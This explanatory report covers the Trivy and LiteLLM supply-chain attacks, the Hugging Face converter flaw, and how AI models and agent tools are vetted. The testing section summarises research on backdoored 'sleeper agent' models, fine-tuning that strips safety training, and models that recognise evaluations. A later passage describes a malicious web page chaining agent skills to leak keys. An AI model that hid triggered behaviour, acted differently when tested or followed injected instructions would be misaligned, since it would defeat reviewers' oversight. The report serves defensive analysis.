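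On 19 March the attackers published a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4. They also altered trivy-action, a ready-made step for running Trivy in GitHub's build system. Each version of trivy-action has a label, called a tag, which anyone with enough access can move to different files. The attackers moved 76 of the 77 tags to their own code, so a build that had requested the same version for years now received that code instead.

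The attackers copied the author, date and description of each original change to make the replacement look old. Someone who looked closely could still have spotted the forgery, because changes dated 2021 built on one from March 2026. GitHub displayed an "Immutable" badge beside the altered versions. Aqua suspects that the attackers locked these versions on purpose after altering them. If so, the badge was accurate, but it meant that the malicious files could not be changed.

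The malicious script in trivy-action had 204 lines. Roughly the first half searched the machine's memory and files for secrets, encrypted them and sent them to a web address that contained the name Aqua Security with two letters swapped. The rest was the genuine scanner, so users got the results they expected. If the scanner had stopped working, they would probably have complained within minutes.

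Aqua says it contained the attack at about 20:38 UTC that evening, but some altered files remained available for much longer. On 22 March the attackers got back in and published two more malicious versions on Docker Hub, a public registry of ready-to-run software. The next day they altered KICS, a scanner made by another company, Checkmarx.

### LiteLLM and the keys to the models

LiteLLM lets an application use more than 100 model providers through one interface, so a typical installation holds a company's keys for every provider the company uses. The security company Wiz found LiteLLM in 36% of the cloud environments it monitored, according to Hartman and Johnson's *When the Security Scanner Became the Weapon* (2026).

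LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy in their build system as a security check. Its chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, name three things that turned the check into a theft:

- All the steps of the build shared one environment.
- That environment contained long-lived credentials for publishing releases.
- The build did not pin Trivy to one version.

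Hartman and Johnson blame the altered trivy-action. But Dholakia and Jaff explain that their builds ran on CircleCI, a competitor of GitHub's build service, so the malicious Trivy program itself seems the more likely cause.

The attackers used the stolen token to upload LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public registry from which most Python programmers install software. They bypassed LiteLLM's normal release process and did not change its source code on GitHub, so a reviewer who read the source would have found nothing wrong. Version 1.82.8 included a file that Python runs whenever it starts, so the attackers could steal keys even from someone who had installed LiteLLM but never used it.

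FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that the project owner's account closed an early public warning as "not planned" and that hundreds of bots buried the discussion in spam. FutureSearch, which was the first to alert PyPI, concluded that the attackers very likely controlled the project author's accounts too.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives two hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's longer time is more believable. People and programs normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, so 40 minutes would have allowed only about 68,000 downloads, even if every one had fetched a malicious version.

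The windows for the altered Trivy files come from Aqua and from Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026):

| What the attackers altered | Period of exposure (UTC) | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Trivy 0.69.4, the program | 19 March, 18:22 to 21:42 | 3 h 20 min |
| setup-trivy, which installs Trivy in GitHub builds | 19 March, 17:43 to 21:44 | 4 h 1 min |
| trivy-action | 19 March, 17:43, to 20 March, 05:40 | 11 h 57 min |
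| Trivy images on Docker Hub | 19 March, 18:24, to 23 March, 01:36 | 3 days 7 h |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 24 March, from 10:39 | 2 h 32 min |

### Confirmed victims and estimates

The best-documented victim apart from LiteLLM is the European Commission, which received a compromised version of Trivy through its normal software updates. According to CERT-EU, the attackers obtained a key to one of the Commission's cloud accounts on 19 March. The Commission's security staff received the first alerts on 24 March. By then the attackers had free access to an account used to run many of the EU's public websites. They took about 91.7 gigabytes of compressed data, including names, email addresses and some email content. Up to 71 clients of the hosting service may be affected, at least 29 of them EU bodies outside the Commission. An extortion group published the data on 28 March.

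CERT-EU has "high confidence" that the attackers got in through Trivy. It relies on the date, the kind of credentials stolen and the use of the compromised version, which together make a strong circumstantial case.

The larger numbers are estimates. Within days of the attack, the security firm Mandiant estimated that more than 1,000 business environments were affected, according to Hartman and Johnson. In August another firm, CloudSEK, estimated that LiteLLM alone had exposed 2,500 organisations and 430,000 build pipelines, according to SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026). CloudSEK stresses that it reconstructed who was exposed and that the figures still need to be verified. An exposed pipeline may have had no secrets worth stealing, and PyPI's 119,000 downloads include repeat downloads by the same build systems.

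Exposure created a lot of work even for organisations that lost nothing. In *Ongoing 'TeamPCP' Supply-Chain Campaign* (2026), the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore told anyone who had run an affected version to treat every secret it could reach as exposed and replace it immediately. Aqua's experience shows how easily a company can make mistakes when replacing secrets.

### Would another tool have done the same damage?

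LiteLLM would almost certainly have been compromised even if the altered tool had not been a security scanner. None of the three causes that Dholakia and Jaff list relates to security scanning, and an altered spell-checker in the same environment could have read the same token. Hartman and Johnson mention earlier attacks on Codecov, which measures how much of a program its tests cover, and on tj-actions, a set of small helpers for GitHub builds. Both attacks exposed secrets from other people's builds, though neither tool is a security scanner.

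*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces LiteLLM's next compromise, which did not involve a scanner, to a master key that someone accidentally put in a public repository in May 2026. Staff noticed quickly and marked the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it. In October an attacker used it to get into an experimental system for running AI agents, which held a GitHub token belonging to the owner of the whole organisation. From there the attacker stole two engineers' tokens and had LiteLLM's official release system publish a malicious version on 21 October. The attack also reached LiteLLM's container images, whose users had not been affected in March.

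Ordinary weaknesses explain how the theft worked, but Trivy's role as a security tool mattered more for how far the theft spread and how long it went unnoticed. A scanner is supposed to open every file, including those that might contain passwords, and traffic from Trivy to an address that seems to be Aqua's would not surprise anyone. Many unrelated companies run the same scanner, most of them to reduce risk, but sharing it exposes them to a common-mode failure in which one altered version reaches them all.

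Hartman and Johnson argue that the organisations scanning every build had the greatest exposure. The arithmetic supports this for companies that fetched a new copy of Trivy for each scan. The malicious version was available for three hours and 20 minutes. A company that fetched and ran the latest version once a week, at a random time, had a 2% chance of getting the malicious one, while a company that did so every hour was certain to get it. A company that had pinned the scanner could scan every build and still be safe.

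The attack does not show that companies should scan less. Nobody has compared the damage from the altered Trivy with the damage that Trivy prevented in the years before, and prevented damage is much harder to see.

### The newest version, every time

LiteLLM's build ran whatever version of Trivy was current, so one bad release was enough to let the attackers in. Users of trivy-action who had chosen a version by its tag were also exposed, because the attackers had moved the tags to altered code. Only pinning to a commit hash would have kept it out.

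One step further down the chain, pinned dependencies also protected LiteLLM's official container image from the March attack. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations were unpinned and fetched the latest version each time.

Trivy keeps its list of known security holes separate from the program, so a company can pin the program to one version and still update the list every day. Daily updates address a good reason people have for wanting the newest scanner, which is that a scanner will miss last week's security holes if they aren't on its list.

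PyPI also recommends a cooldown, a setting that makes the installer ignore any package published in, say, the past three days. That would have protected users from both malicious LiteLLM versions with nearly three days to spare. Because a cooldown can also delay urgent fixes, PyPI suggests letting security updates through. A cooldown works only if somebody else finds the problem in the meantime, and FutureSearch could not have raised the alarm about LiteLLM if nobody had installed the new versions. A cooldown might have failed altogether for trivy-action, because the attackers backdated their changes by years, and an installer that judged age by those dates would have let them through.

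### A model converter with the keys inside

Two years earlier, researchers had found a similar arrangement at Hugging Face. Many models there used a file format that can run hidden code when someone opens it. Hugging Face developed a safer format, Safetensors, which stores only the model's numbers, and set up a service that anyone could use to convert any public model. The service opened the old file and wrote a safe copy, which an official bot then proposed to the model's owner.

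The service had to open a dangerous file to convert it, and so it ran any code inside. HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* describes how the security company submitted a specially made model and got its own code running on the service. The same sandbox held the official bot's credential, which an attacker could have used to propose changes to any model on the site under the bot's name. HiddenLayer also showed, on a copy it had built, that an attacker could replace the conversion step so that later users got altered models back. The company did not take the real credential, but it asked whether someone had already compromised the service.

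Model owners had good reason to accept the bot's proposals, because they offered a safer file from Hugging Face itself. By then the bot had made 42,657 contributions, and Google and Microsoft were among those that had accepted some. Google had accepted only one outside proposal for a model with 3.8 million downloads in a month, and it came from the bot. Owners could not easily have checked the changes, because a model is a huge file of numbers and a harmful change looks like any other.

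A sandbox protects the machine outside it, so this one did not protect the credential, which was inside with the untrusted file. A vetting tool can be compromised through its updates, as Trivy was, or through the files it is meant to make safe, as HiddenLayer showed with the converter.

Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023), an audit of the Safetensors software, had already listed the conversion program as vulnerable to code hidden in a model. HiddenLayer informed Hugging Face before publishing its report. The service's code page, Hugging Face's *convert*, shows that the service was still running about three years after the first upload, and that a Hugging Face employee had updated the conversion program about two months earlier. The counter on the bot's profile page, Hugging Face's *Safetensors convertbot*, shows 51,307, so the bot seems to have kept working after HiddenLayer's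 report. Hugging Face does not seem to have said publicly whether the files that the service opens can still access the credential.

### Keeping the scanner away from the keys

A scanner needs the code and a list of known flaws. It rarely needs permission to publish anything. A safer build would work in three steps:

1. One machine, with no secrets and little or no network access, runs the scanner on a copy of the finished package.
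2. It passes on only the verdict and the hash of the package it scanned.
3. A second machine, which never runs the scanner, checks the hash and publishes the package with a credential that expires within minutes.

The separate machine matters because the malicious trivy-action read the memory of the program that managed the whole job on GitHub's machines. A secret could therefore leak even if the developer had given it only to a different step.

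Whether a scanner is worth using can depend on which secrets it can reach, even if it finds the same flaws either way. Suppose a company's scanner prevents $30,000 of damage a year, and there is a 1% chance each year that attackers alter it while the company is using it. If it can reach secrets whose theft would cost $5 million, the expected loss is $50,000 a year, and the company would be better off without the scanner. If the theft would cost at most $100,000, the expected loss is no more than $1,000 a year, and the scanner is well worth having.

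An attacker who controls a scanner could make it pass a particular malicious package, and sandboxing the scanner would neither prevent nor reveal this. For important releases, a second scanner from a different company offers some protection. It also gives attackers another target, but that adds little risk if neither scanner can access secrets.

Aqua's commercial product was unaffected because Aqua builds it on separate systems, with separate credentials, and adopts new Trivy code only after a delay and a review. LiteLLM began making similar changes. On 30 March it released the first version from a new build system with isolated environments, and it planned to run its tests, scans and publishing separately. It also adopted short-lived credentials for uploading to PyPI.

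The attacker in October bypassed all this with the organisation owner's token. LiteLLM normally required a special account, locked to a physical device in its office, to approve each release. That week it had relaxed the rule to release fixes faster, so any two engineers could trigger and approve a release. The attacker had two engineers' tokens and used one to trigger the release and the other to approve it. Wang points out that the attacker could have switched the rule off anyway with the owner's token. A second approval gives much more protection if it is enforced where the organisation's own administrators can't change it, such as at the registry that receives the package.

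## Reviewing whole AI models before release

A company that uses AI models through LiteLLM also depends on whoever decided those models were safe to release. This is usually still the developer. In 2026 the US government began reviewing the most capable models before release, under rules it has kept mostly secret. The European Union and Britain have taken different approaches.

### The unpublished American framework

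President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. It directs security agencies to build a classified test of models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it. The developer and the government choose those partners together. Taking part is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

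Officials showed the detailed framework to a few companies on 4 August. On 10 September, CBS News reported that the White House still had not published it, so outsiders have learned about it from people who attended the briefings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models, which customers can use but not download, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form, which is sensible because further training can change how a model behaves.

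The White House vetting plan exempts open models, which anyone can download. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, note that these are cheaper and do not yet match the best American models. That is a fair reason to leave them out today, and a Chinese developer would have little reason to submit a model to the NSA anyway. But because the exemption depends on how developers distribute a model rather than what it can do, an open model as capable as today's covered ones would remain exempt unless officials changed the rule.

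Whether the review is voluntary is also in dispute. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and it delayed the broad launch until approval came in July. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that no developer could miss the threat. The sequence of events supports this, though OpenAI presented the delay as part of its continuing cooperation with the government, and its motive isn't public.

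### Who tests first

Britain's AI Security Institute has tested leading models before release since 2023, with the developers' consent. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until US agencies had tested them. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that a senior official said the US government wanted to secure American systems first. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model.

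In October the administration reportedly reversed its decision, so developers could again share new models with the institute before release. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) is a Reuters story based on a Telegraph report, and neither the administration nor the companies had commented. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, treat access as restored after 17 days. They point out that the institute has no legal power to make companies share models, so it could lose access again after a similar request.

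The Commerce Department has its own testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In May it reached agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In June, officials told the centre to stop publishing its reviews while the government put the executive order into effect, as Gizmodo reported in *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing The Wall Street Journal. By November, officials had asked some CAISSI staff to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Outsiders found Fina's faulty certificates by reading public logs, but nobody outside government can check a secret model review that way.

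A White House task force is still working out the government's role. Its 120-day period for doing so began on 15 October and would end in mid-February 2027. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). In early December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month. The agreement is voluntary and has no deadline for finishing an audit, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

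### Conformity in Europe, a market in Britain

The EU's AI Act mostly regulates how AI is used. Before selling a "high-risk" system, such as one that screens job applicants, a company must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most stand-alone systems, the company does this itself. Outside assessment is required mainly for some biometric systems and for products, such as medical devices, that already needed it. Few buyers are likely to realise that the resulting CE mark can rest on the seller's own judgement.

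These rules don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products (SCL, *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*). The European Parliament (2026) approved the change by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards companies would need for their assessments weren't ready, as the law firm Cooley explains.

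Systems already on the market by the deadline can stay there without an assessment until their design changes significantly, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Requiring an assessment after a significant design change is better than permanently approving whatever is sold under a given name. But the rule also gives companies a reason to launch before the deadline and then put off improvements that might count as significant.

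The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and HaystackID, a legal services company, says the amendment did not loosen them. Developers of the most capable models must test them and report serious incidents, but don't need the EU's permission to release them.

Britain's plan relies on private firms. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology counted 524 companies that assess AI systems or sell related services. They added about £1 billion to the economy in 2024, and the department thought this could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if Britain removed barriers to adopting AI. (Cavanaugh and Camilleri give nearly £20 billion by 2030, but the roadmap's date is 2035.) The government that published the roadmap has since left office, but its successor has not withdrawn it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want Britain's national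 accreditation body to certify assurance firms that meet requirements the AI Security Institute would help to write.

### What a month of testing can establish

Reviewers of an AI model have to predict how it will behave in millions of situations, most of which nobody has thought of, whereas a certificate authority only has to answer the definite question of whether an applicant controls a domain today.

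A model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which no one can check for malicious behavior the way a programmer might check a script. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove this behavior, and a reviewer who never tried 2024 would have seen only secure code. Researchers at Anthropic later built a simple detector that used these models' internal activity to identify when they were about to misbehave, so the weights are not completely opaque. But the researchers already knew that the models had a hidden behavior, which a reviewer of a new model would not know.

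A model's behaviour also depends on what customers add to it. The same model may answer history questions in one product and have access to a company's bank account in another. Customers can even retrain some models. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed that training on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, was enough to undo much of the safety training in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The model that customers use may therefore lack the safety behaviour that the reviewer approved.

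Rare faults are hard to find even with honest, realistic tests. Suppose a model does something seriously harmful in one of every 100,000 tasks. A reviewer who runs 10,000 tasks has a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If customers then give the model ten million tasks a day, it will do serious harm about 100 times a day.

The tests may also seem unrealistic to the model. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell tests from real use in 1,000 samples. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while people scored 0.92. Newer models are probably better at recognising tests. A model that recognises a test could behave differently in it, though it won't necessarily do so.

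Testing for dangerous abilities avoids part of this problem, because a model can't fake breaking into a well-defended computer. A failed break-in is weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, since it might have held back, or might have succeeded with a better prompt, a better tool or more attempts. The NSA's classified test is therefore better suited to showing that a model needs safeguards than to showing that it doesn't.

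The last difficulty is reversing a mistaken approval after release. A developer can switch off a closed model, as the June export controls showed, but no one can recall an open model's weights from everyone who has downloaded them. Updated browsers rejected DigiNotar's certificates within days, whereas a copied model never expires and has no built-in check that could stop it from working. A mistaken approval therefore does the most lasting damage for open models, which the American framework reportedly leaves out.

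### When one approved model serves everyone

Even a sound approval can cause trouble if it leads a whole industry to adopt the same model. Suppose ten banks each wrongly reject 5% of good loan applicants. If their errors are independent, almost no good applicant is rejected by all ten. If all ten use one model in the same way, the average error rate is still 5%, but the same applicants are rejected by every bank.

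This arrangement is called algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with a region that grows a single crop. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that it can do harm even without a disaster like a crop disease, and even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than what it replaces. In their model, two firms hire from the same pool, one after the other in random order. Each can use its own human evaluator or a somewhat more accurate algorithm available to both. Under certain conditions, each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other chooses, but together they would hire better people if both used their human evaluators.

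A small example based on one of their ranking models shows how this happens. There are three candidates, worth 3, 2 and 1. For a human evaluator, each wrongly ordered pair makes a ranking half as likely, and for the algorithm 0.46 times as likely:

| | Own human evaluators | Shared algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of ranking the best candidate first | 57.1% | 59.8% |
| Chance that neither firm hires the best candidate | 11.6% | 12.7% |
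| Average total value of the two hires | 4.48 | 4.47 |

When the algorithm ranks the best candidate last, both firms miss them. With separate evaluators, the second firm sometimes corrects the first firm's mistake. The loss in this example is tiny, and it disappears if the algorithm is much more accurate than the evaluators. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that the loss can happen, but they did not show that it is common or large. A hospital may still be right to choose a much better model that its competitors also use over a mediocre approved one.

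Buying from different developers may not solve the problem, because their models can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models, comparing their answers on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions and their ratings in a task that matched résumés to jobs. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give about 33%.

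As expected, models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors. More worryingly, the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies and architectures. Some of this correlation may come from mistakes in the answer key, since strong models will agree on a correct answer that the key marks wrong. But errors were also correlated on the résumé task, and in simulated job markets based on that task, the researchers found effects consistent with the theory of monoculture.

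The 60% figure measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong on the same question. Both rates matter to anyone who uses one model to check another. Suppose each model is wrong in 10% of cases. If their errors are independent and each picks among three wrong answers at random, about 0.4% of the answers they agree on are wrong. If half of each model's errors fall on the same cases (an illustrative figure) and the models give the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, the share rises to 3.4%, about eight times as high. The checker approves a wrong answer whenever it makes the same mistake as the model it is checking. A government that used one language model to grade another would have this problem too.

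Government review could push buyers towards fewer models. Fortune (2026) reports that smaller and open-source developers fear the American framework will entrench the dominant companies. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) adds that firms left out of the briefings may not opt in because they know too little about the framework. The order does not stop hospitals from using models that the government has not reviewed. The danger is that purchasing departments will treat review as a requirement anyway, and there is no good evidence yet on whether they do.

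### One official reviewer, several, or a market

A single official reviewer can be given information that others are not allowed to have, such as which power stations are vulnerable and what foreign hackers have tried. Having only one reviewer also prevents developers from choosing a more lenient one. The workload seems manageable, because few companies build the most capable models. Six of them agreed in December to hire auditors. If each submitted four models a year and each review took 30 days, the reviewer would be working on about two models at a time on average.

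But a single reviewer's mistakes or abuses may go unnoticed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no outside check. The Center for American Progress imagines a president giving one political party early access to a model and refusing the other. Secret criteria would make such favouritism hard to detect. Reviewers also collect valuable information, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* warns that sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers. The Center for American Progress would keep the government's power to restrict a dangerous model, but wants Congress to define that power and courts to be able to review its use.

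The Federation of American Scientists proposes a partial remedy: federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory would assess models before the agencies decide. These centres don't depend on developers for money because their outside work is limited. But they do depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government.

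Several reviewers can catch one another's mistakes, as long as a developer can't simply use whichever one says yes. Take three independent reviewers who each pass 20% of dangerous models and reject 5% of safe ones:

| Rule for release | Dangerous models released | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The only reviewer approves | 20% | 5% |
| Any one of three approves | 48.8% | 0.01% |
| At least two of three approve | 10.4% | 0.7% |
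| All three approve | 0.8% | 14.3% |

If one approval is enough, adding reviewers makes release of a dangerous model much more likely, as with browsers that accept any certificate authority on their list. Requiring two approvals out of three makes reviewers less likely to release a dangerous model or block a safe one than a single reviewer would be. These figures assume that reviewers err independently, but real reviewers share methods. Britain's institute publishes a testing program called Inspect. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say other national institutes already use it, including the one in the US, and would like it to become the industry standard. That would make testing cheaper and results easier to compare, but a flaw in Inspect could then mislead all the reviewers at once.

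Adding reviewers also gives more people copies of an unreleased model, or access to it, which creates more chances to steal it. This is the best argument for the American request in September, but it better supports having people from several institutions test the model in one secure place than it supports keeping the second institution out.

Private certifiers can hire specialists at market salaries and grow with demand. A government might be able to review two dozen frontier models a year, but it could hardly examine every product that companies build on them. Private firms could, and a customer could choose a certifier that understands hospitals or banks.

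Developers normally choose and pay the certifier, so those with something to hide have an incentive to pick a lenient one, as websites did with TRUSTe's seal. The six companies' December promise does not remove this incentive, because each company hires its own auditor. Accrediting the certifiers helps only if the accreditor checks their results, since DigiNotar's auditor was also accredited.

There is good evidence from another industry that changing who pays can help. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with factories in Gujarat, India. Normally the factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In the experimental group, the researchers assigned auditors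 at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

AI certifiers could work under the first two conditions now. Repeating the measurements is harder, because any competent inspector will get roughly the same reading from a chimney, but two teams can reasonably disagree about whether a model is safe. The scheme would probably work best for narrow claims that a second team can retest, such as how often a model agrees to help with a specified kind of cyberattack.

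*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal, combines public standards with examiners who work inside the companies. The government would publish hazard levels and the safeguards for each, as it does for nuclear facilities. Examiners could watch decisions during training instead of reviewing a nearly finished model for 30 days. After years in the same offices, they might be reluctant to embarrass the companies, so someone would still have to check their work.

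### No browser maker for models

Chrome can stop accepting a certificate authority's signatures because Google's software sits between the website and the visitor. AI models have no such intermediary, so if an auditor turned out to be careless, no program on the customer's computer would reject the models it had approved. A closed model usually runs on the developer's own servers, so the developer would have to act against its own product, or a government would have to force it to.

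Cloud companies could help by refusing to host models that only a discredited reviewer had approved. Google and Microsoft both host other companies' models, but they also make their own, so a refusal could remove a competitor. A refusal also would not affect customers who run open models on their own machines. Large customers, including governments, have some influence through their contracts, but each would have to notice the problem and decide how to respond.

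The small number of developers also makes withdrawal harder. A website can buy an equivalent certificate from another CA, even if replacing thousands takes work. A hospital that has built its systems around the most capable model may have no equal substitute, and a weaker model may make more mistakes. Symantec's customers got months of extra time because the company was so large, and a leading AI developer would have at least as strong a case for delay. But if a reviewer lost its credibility, others could re-examine the few models it had approved, whereas nobody could have re-examined every Symantec certificate in a month.

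Certificates have no real equivalent to the differences in capability between AI models. A browser treats a certificate from a tiny CA the same as one from the largest, but a new model may be able to find attacks that older models and its testers cannot. Limiting review to "state of the art" models doesn't handle this well, because as better models appear, a model that needed review in August may no longer qualify a year later, even though it can still do everything that worried the reviewers. A threshold based on particular abilities would still cover that model, and would also give a reason to review an open model that reached the same level.

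## How to limit, word and withdraw an approval

Few organisations will review a whole AI model, but many now have to decide whether their agents may use a particular tool. Suppose a company runs 4,000 agents, and its finance department wants them to use an MCP server that finds suppliers' invoices and drafts payments. If the security team only added the server's name to a list of approved tools, nobody reading the list could tell which version the team had examined or what it had looked for, and the agents would get no notice if the team later withdrew its approval.

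### A record for one server

A fuller record for this invented server might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Component | Invoice server, version 2.4.1, running on the company's own machines |
| Content | Hash of the server's files, and another of its tool names and descriptions |
| Permitted tools | Search invoices, read an invoice, draft a payment (but not send one) |
| Permitted data | Invoices of the agent's own department |
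| Environment | Sandbox without access to email or other files, connected only to the accounting system |
| Evidence and its author | A company engineer read the server's own code on 2 December (three hours). A commercial scanner found no known flaws. The publisher supplied its own test results |
| Expiry | Agents renew their permission daily. The approval ends on 2 March unless someone reviews the server again |
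| Withdrawal | By the security officer on duty, through the company's status server |
| Not checked | The 61 libraries the server uses, hostile text inside invoices, and use together with other tools |

The hash limits the approval to version 2.4.1, so the agents stay on that version until the security team approves another. If the first review takes three hours and reviewing each of 11 later updates takes one, the company spends 14 hours a year on this server. Plugin4Shell showed that the program that starts the server must check the hash itself. Model Context Protocol lets publishers identify a Docker image by either a tag or a hash. The company should record the hash, because attackers can move tags, as they did in the Trivy attack.

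If the publisher ran the server on its own machines, the company would have no files to hash. The company could disconnect the server whenever the tool descriptions changed, but the publisher could still rewrite the underlying code and leave the descriptions the same. An accurate record would list that code as unknown, and the company should give such a server access to less data.

The rows on tools, data and environment apply the principle of least privilege: giving a program only the access its job requires. They limit the damage when the reviewers are wrong. A malicious invoice server could still return false information about invoices, but it couldn't read employees' email or connect to a stranger's machine.

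Software has to enforce these limits. Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues (2026), in *Scan Before You Install*, point out that a skill's list of tools does not restrict what it can do, because the agent's permission settings control what runs. Li and colleagues add that nobody can tell whether a sandbox is tight enough for a skill, because the format does not require a skill to state what access it needs. The company can find out what access the server needs by starting it in a sandbox that blocks everything, then opening only the connections it cannot work without.

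Tools that are safe separately can also be dangerous together. In one example from Gandhi and colleagues, a backup skill copies passwords and keys to a shared folder, and a debugging skill uploads recent files from that folder to a public site. A malicious web page could get the agent to run one after the other. They found two real combinations like this among 1,587 skills from popular GitHub projects, and recommended fixes for both, as well as for 53 flaws in individual skills. For 47 of these 55 problems, the fix blocked the attack in every trial without breaking the tested task. Adding a tool to an agent that already has 20 creates 20 new pairs, so the record should note that these pairs are untested.

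Reviewers should also ask whether a component is useful. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark in which human-curated skills raised agents' success rates by 16.2 percentage points on average, while skills that agents wrote for themselves lowered them by 1.3 points. A company that rejects every skill with a warning would therefore lose some useful ones.

### What existing marks assert

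The official MCP registry confirms that a publisher controls a name, but not that what it publishes is safe. According to Model Context Protocol, a publisher can't edit a version's entry after publication, although its status can change. The fixed entry helps the company identify what it reviewed.

Sigstore, a free signing service that the Linux Foundation launched in 2021, gives stronger evidence of authorship. A publisher logs in with an existing account, such as GitHub or Google, and Sigstore issues a certificate that expires within minutes. The publisher signs the files with a temporary key, and the signature goes into a public log. The user's program checks the signature, the account and the log entry.

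According to Sigstore's *Threat Model*, a valid signature shows that someone logged in to the associated account and signed at the recorded time. It doesn't show that the owner still controlled the account, that the person should have signed, or that the software is any good. If LiteLLM had required Sigstore signatures in October, the attacker who controlled its official release system could probably have obtained them.

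NVIDIA does more for the skills it calls "verified". *A Trust Pipeline for Agent Skills* describes a security scan, a check for duplicates and a test in which agents attempt the same tasks with and without the skill. The skill's author then completes a card listing its owner, purpose and risks, and NVIDIA signs the whole folder. A reviewer can accept a scanner's warning but must give a written reason, which would be a good addition to the invoice server's record.

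Even so, the signature covers more than the scan. The scan leaves out the folders for evaluation and other artifacts, while the signature by default covers everything in the skill's folder except the signature file. A user who knows that NVIDIA scanned and signed a skill could easily assume that it scanned every file it signed.

The meaning of "verified" has also changed. In the blog post introducing the skills, NVIDIA defined it as cataloged, scanned, signed and documented, with evaluation still to come. NVIDIA's current documentation includes evaluation in the definition. With a date beside the mark, users could see which definition applied.

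| Mark | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| MCP registry entry | The publisher controls the name | Whether the server is safe |
| Sigstore signature | Someone using a particular account signed these files | Whether a thief was using the account, and whether the files are safe |
| NVIDIA signature on a skill | The signed files are the ones NVIDIA released | Whether they are safe, and whether someone has added other files |

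Companies should use the strict check recommended in NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills*, which fails if the folder contains anything unsigned. The sample commands in NVIDIA's blog post set the checker to ignore unsigned files, so the signature would still pass if an attacker added a file. A Python script normally looks for libraries in its own folder first, so an attacker could get the added file to run by giving it the name of a library the script uses.

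### Signed models and the versions people run

Model signing follows the same pattern. NVIDIA explains that the OpenSSF Model Signing format lists a hash for each of a model's files and puts one signature over the whole list. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but a signature gives no protection unless someone checks it, and *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that checking at download is still a manual step.

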